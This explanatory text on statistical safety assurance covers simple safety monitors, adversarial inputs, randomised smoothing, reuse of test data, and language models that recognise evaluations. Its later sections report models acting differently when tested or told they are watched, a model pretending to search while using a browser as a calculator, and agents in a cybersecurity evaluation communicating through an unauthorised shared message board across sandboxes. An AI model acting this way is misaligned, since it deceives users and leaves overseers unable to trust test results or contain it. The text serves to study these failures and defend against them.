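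The claim of perfection is more plausible for a simple safety monitor. Littlewood and Rushby developed this argument in 2012 for systems with one complex channel and one channel that is "possibly perfect". For a taxiing aircraft, the monitor could be a short program that applies the brakes when satellite positioning shows that the aircraft is more than 5 metres from the centreline. Engineers can specify such a program completely and prove it correct.

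Suppose the network lets the aircraft drift past 5 metres in at most one run in a thousand, and the monitor has passed 10,000 simulated drifts with $\theta = 0.9$. The probability of an accident in the next run is then at most

$$0.001 \times 0.000004 = 4 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Supporting a similar figure by testing whole runs would take more than 700 million runs. The calculation does not assume that the network and the monitor fail independently, but the simulated drifts have to resemble those the network causes. If the network fails mainly in storms that also disturb the satellite signal, tests in clear weather will be misleading. The monitor's sensors and the brakes also have to work, so the 0.9 has to cover them as well as the monitor's few lines of code.

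This solution works well where a simple measurement can identify danger and a simple action, such as stopping, is always safe, but a car in traffic often has neither. To decide whether to brake for an object, the monitor has to recognise it, which is the task that required a neural network. A monitor built from samples of the network's behaviour, like the one Bensalem and colleagues propose, has only a statistical guarantee, so engineers cannot claim that it is perfect.

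### Binary and probabilistic views of safety

Bensalem and colleagues describe a wider disagreement about what safety means. On the binary view, engineers should establish exactly what a system can and cannot do, which gives a safety boundary within which they can operate it with confidence. On the probabilistic view, the boundary of a complex system is blurred, and engineers should measure how likely the various outcomes are and manage the risk. Bensalem and colleagues favour the probabilistic view for systems with learned components, and think the binary view applies mainly to simpler, more predictable ones.

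The dispute is older than neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some practitioners they respected opposed assigning any probabilities to design faults. These critics considered the numbers impossible to obtain and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion", and wanted better engineering practices instead. Others cited the same impossibility to defend DO-178B, an aviation standard that did not require software to have a demonstrated failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

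The critics are right that a precise figure can hide a weak assumption, as the example with ice shows. But Littlewood and Strigini reply persuasively that anyone choosing between two sets of engineering practices has to argue that one makes accidents less frequent, which is already a claim about probability. They also consider it a benefit of the method when a calculation shows little ground for confidence before deployment, because the doubt was there anyway.

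Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea of a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, beyond which no software can be assured. How low a failure probability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. Fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical since 1993, so the main doubt is now often whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct. If the evidence still falls short, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest options besides not deploying the system. Its operators can admit that they have only limited confidence in its safety, or society can openly make a political decision about risk and accept a less strict requirement, at least for the system's first years.

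## Adversarial inputs and systems that react to testing

The calculations for rare failures assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing an input that makes the system fail. The calculations are also unreliable for a system that behaves differently under test, because the test runs don't sample its behaviour in use. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve either problem.

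### A failing input near every ordinary one

Suppose 20 of the 72,000 pixels in a TaxiNet image are each equally likely to be light or dark, independently, and the network fails only when all 20 match one particular pattern. The failure probability is $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million. But anyone who knows the pattern can make the network fail on any image by changing at most 20 pixels, ten on average.

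Ordinary errors can be just as close to an image, without any special pattern, because images have so many dimensions. In the simplest geometric case, a flat boundary separates the images that the network gets right from those it gets wrong. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of an image's 216,000 colour values moves the image about $\sigma\sqrt{216{,}000}$, or $465\sigma$, but hardly any of that movement is towards the boundary. If the noise carries the image across the boundary once in a million tries, the boundary is only $4.75\sigma$ away, so an attacker who moves straight towards it has to go only about a hundredth as far as the noise does. Reducing the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the boundary, from $2.33\sigma$ to $4.75\sigma$.

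*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares this flat-boundary model with real image classifiers. In one example, the model predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and an attack found one at 0.159. In another, the predicted distance was 0.246, and the attack found an error at 0.189. The model is therefore crude but gives the right order of magnitude.

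*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves that, for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error, whatever the network. This distance is greatest when all the errors lie in a single cap. Even then, in 216,000 dimensions with an error rate of one in a million, it is at most about 1% of the sphere's radius. This is an example of concentration of measure, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes as the tendency of most of the probability to lie close to every large enough set. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

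When an attacker controls an outcome, a model checker represents it as a choice instead of a probability. In the TaxiNet model, an attacker who controlled the network's estimates could raise the probability of exceeding the heading limit within two moves from about 0.98% to 100%. For the AI agent that redacts files before sending them, the worst-case probability of a leak rises from 0.3 to 1 if an outsider can write a file that makes the redaction tool fail.

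### A worst-case guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing is a notable exception, because it uses random samples to prove a claim about every possible small change to an input. It replaces a network's answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, add random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and note the network's most common answer.
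2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that answer.
3. Use the count to calculate a one-sided lower confidence limit $q$ for the probability of that answer.
4. If $q$ is above one half, certify the answer within the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability $q$. If all 100,000 copies agree and $\delta = 0.001$, then $q = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$ and $\Phi^{-1}(q) \approx 3.81$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is about 1.9. With probability at least 99.9% over the random noise, no change to the image smaller than 1.9 can alter the winner of the vote. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, where each colour value lies between 0 and 1.

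The theorem works by considering the worst network consistent with the count. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The winner loses the most votes if the network's boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. Even then, after a change of size $r$, the winner's probability is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - r/\sigma\big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the method works for networks of any size. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the network's answer on a single image, which a tiny change may still alter.

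The radius grows very slowly with the number of samples. Certifying a radius of 2.5 with the same noise would take about 24 million copies, all in agreement. Reducing $\delta$ lowers the radius only slightly. *LipNeXt* (2026), which extends a rival method that uses no random sampling to billion-parameter networks, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. But cutting $\delta$ from 0.001 to one in a million lowers the radius in the example only from 1.91 to 1.82.

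### What smoothing costs and what it leaves out

The main cost is accuracy, since strong noise hides details that the network needs. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with $\sigma = 0.5$ got 57% of images right on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and could certify 37% as correct within a radius of 1.0. Newer versions remove most of the noise with a generative image model before classifying the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report the following results, using 10,000 samples per image:

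| Radius | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 | Noise chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

Each figure is the share of images the method certifies as correct within the radius. The 0% arises because 10,000 samples with noise of 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.6. The last column shows Sun and colleagues' own method, in which a second smoothed network picks the noise level. It avoids the worst results of either fixed level, but a fixed level of 0.5 is better up to a radius of 1.5.

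The certificates are also slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image, but only 0.15 seconds to classify one by a vote of 100 copies. Engineers could therefore certify images during testing and use the faster vote in operation. An attacker might still make that vote so close that the system abstains.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as the state of the art in certified robustness because it scales to large networks. But the certified radii are small compared with many realistic attacks. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 1.9 allows every colour value to change by only about 1.25 steps out of 255. A sticker of 50 × 50 pixels that changes each colour value by half the full range amounts to a change of 43 on the same scale. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points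 out that rotating or shifting the image usually exceeds the radius too. Versions of smoothing exist for some geometric changes, but each certificate covers only the kind of change it was designed for, and tampering with the training data is a separate problem.

As with any proof of local robustness, the certified answer can still be wrong. A network that classifies every aircraft as centred would get the largest possible radius on every image. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker may have altered an image before the system certifies it, in which case the certificate applies to the answer the attacker caused. They worry that the word "guaranteed" will lead users to drop other security measures. This is a fair criticism of how people present certificates, but not of the theorem. Engineers can address part of the problem by measuring, on fresh labelled images, how many answers are both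 correct and certified.

### Reusing test data

A test result is also weaker evidence if engineers have used the same test to improve the system. Suppose that 100 versions of a network all have a true error rate of 10%, and a team tests each version on the same 1,000 images. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the version with the best score will make only about 76 mistakes. The one-sided 95% upper limit for 76 mistakes is 9.1%, which is below the true rate. Dividing $\delta$ by 100 corrects for the number of versions and raises the limit above the true rate, to 10.7%.

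This correction works if the team lists the versions before testing. Normally, engineers design each version in response to the last result. If they learn only whether each version passed, the possible results of 20 rounds can lead to about a million different versions. Dividing $\delta$ among all of these makes the margin in a one-sided Hoeffding bound about 2.4 times as wide. If the engineers train the network on the images it failed, this kind of correction is not available. A network that has memorised all 1,000 test images will pass even if it fails on most others.

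Fresh data restores the ordinary guarantee if it comes from the right distribution and the engineers finish the design before looking at it. Cohen and colleagues follow this rule within a single certificate, using 100 noisy copies of the input to choose an answer and a separate set of copies to estimate its probability. If a system fails on the fresh data and the engineers change it, they need another fresh set. Repeating this is hard when the requirement is at most one failure in a million, because each attempt takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

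Committing to predictions in advance provides a similar safeguard. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed the predictions before looking at held-back records of real use. For one kind, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the measured rate was 35.2. If they had adjusted their method to fit the records first, they would not have found out that its predictions could be 21 times too low.

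### When a system can tell a test from real use

Even fresh test data can be misleading if the system recognises that it is a test. Write $a$ for the failure probability when a system treats a situation as a test, $b$ for the failure probability otherwise, and $t$ for the share of test runs that it treats as tests. The failure rate in testing is then

$$p_{\text{test}} = t\,a + (1-t)\,b.$$

The same formula applies in real use, but with a much smaller $t$. If $a = 0$, $b = 0.01$ and $t = 0.99$ during testing, testers will see one failure in 10,000 runs. If the system misclassifies 5% of real situations as tests, then $t = 0.05$ in real use, and it will fail about once in 105 runs.

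In this example, 100,000 test runs without a failure would normally give an upper limit of 0.003%. But only about 1,000 of them provide evidence about $b$, so the limit for $b$ is 0.3%. If the system recognises every test, the tests give no upper limit on $b$.

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The total variation distance between the two kinds of transcript is therefore at least 0.93. The corrections for distribution shift in the previous sections work only for much smaller distances.

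A model that can identify tests when asked may not consider whether it is being tested during an actual test. Williams and colleagues therefore also counted how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Their tests included a set for covert misbehaviour that Apollo Research and OpenAI had introduced in September 2025 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The rates were 1.2% and 26.8% in the two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 0.018% in real conversations.

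These counts are probably too low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models distinguished tests from real use, yet more than 93.9% of their responses did not mention being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model's silence does not show that it is unaware. The value of $t$ that matters for behaviour is therefore hard to measure.

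Models' ability to tell tests from real use seems to be growing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. It measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use, where guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family. Exact comparisons are less reliable, because scores depended on how the researchers worded the question and on which model had written the transcripts.

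### How recognising a test changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters statistically only if $a$ and $b$ differ, and some direct evidence indicates that they do. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal features of the model associated with artificial situations, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic reported that the effects on behaviour appeared modest for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8.

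Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behavior in similar situations in real programming work. The models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

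The model's understanding of the test's aim mattered more than whether it noticed the test. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs when its reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when it assumed the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The test and real situations were only roughly matched, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a test score is too favourable or that subtracting a fixed amount will correct it.

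Telling a model whether anyone is watching can have a similar effect. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. The average difference in rule-following between the monitored and unmonitored versions ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The models were responding to explicit statements about monitoring, so the results don't show how large the difference would be in ordinary use.

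### Making tests look like real use

Williams and colleagues try to make $t$ nearly the same in testing and in use. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. In these simulated conversations, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

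Simulations based on old conversations are a substantial improvement on artificial tests, but they can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use a new capability. Tasks with tools are harder to simulate, because the simulator has to invent what a program or website would have returned, and an inconsistent result can reveal that the situation is artificial.

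Some dangerous situations may have no real examples for a test to copy. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which nobody currently uses such models. A model could reasonably infer from the task alone that it is in a test, however realistic the details. Engineers can include a hidden "treated as a test" state in a Markov model, but without data on how the AI model behaves outside that state, its failure probability there can be anything from 0 to 1. Bounding the harm then requires a safeguard that works whatever the AI model does.

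### Runs that influence one another

Even realistic test runs can provide less evidence than you would expect from their number. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox meant to isolate it.

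If 1,200 independent runs all succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.25%. If the agents share information, one agent's discovery can change what all the others do. In the extreme case where they all succeed or all fail together, the 1,200 runs count as one, and the upper limit is 95%. Even weak dependence matters. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $m$ runs is about as precise as the average of

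$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For $m = 1{,}200$ and $\rho = 0.01$, this is about 92 runs, and the upper limit becomes roughly 3.2%.

Runs of the same fixed network can be independent samples of its behaviour, just as repeated rolls of one loaded die are independent. They become dependent when one run can affect another, for example through shared files, memory or messages.

If engineers cannot rule out communication, they can divide the agents into groups that have no contact with one another and count each group as one sample. Twenty such groups without a failure give an upper limit of about 14%. This is a much weaker result, but it may be more relevant. If a company plans to let a thousand agents work together, testing single agents in isolation would not show how the group behaves. Each sample then has to be a whole group of a thousand agents.
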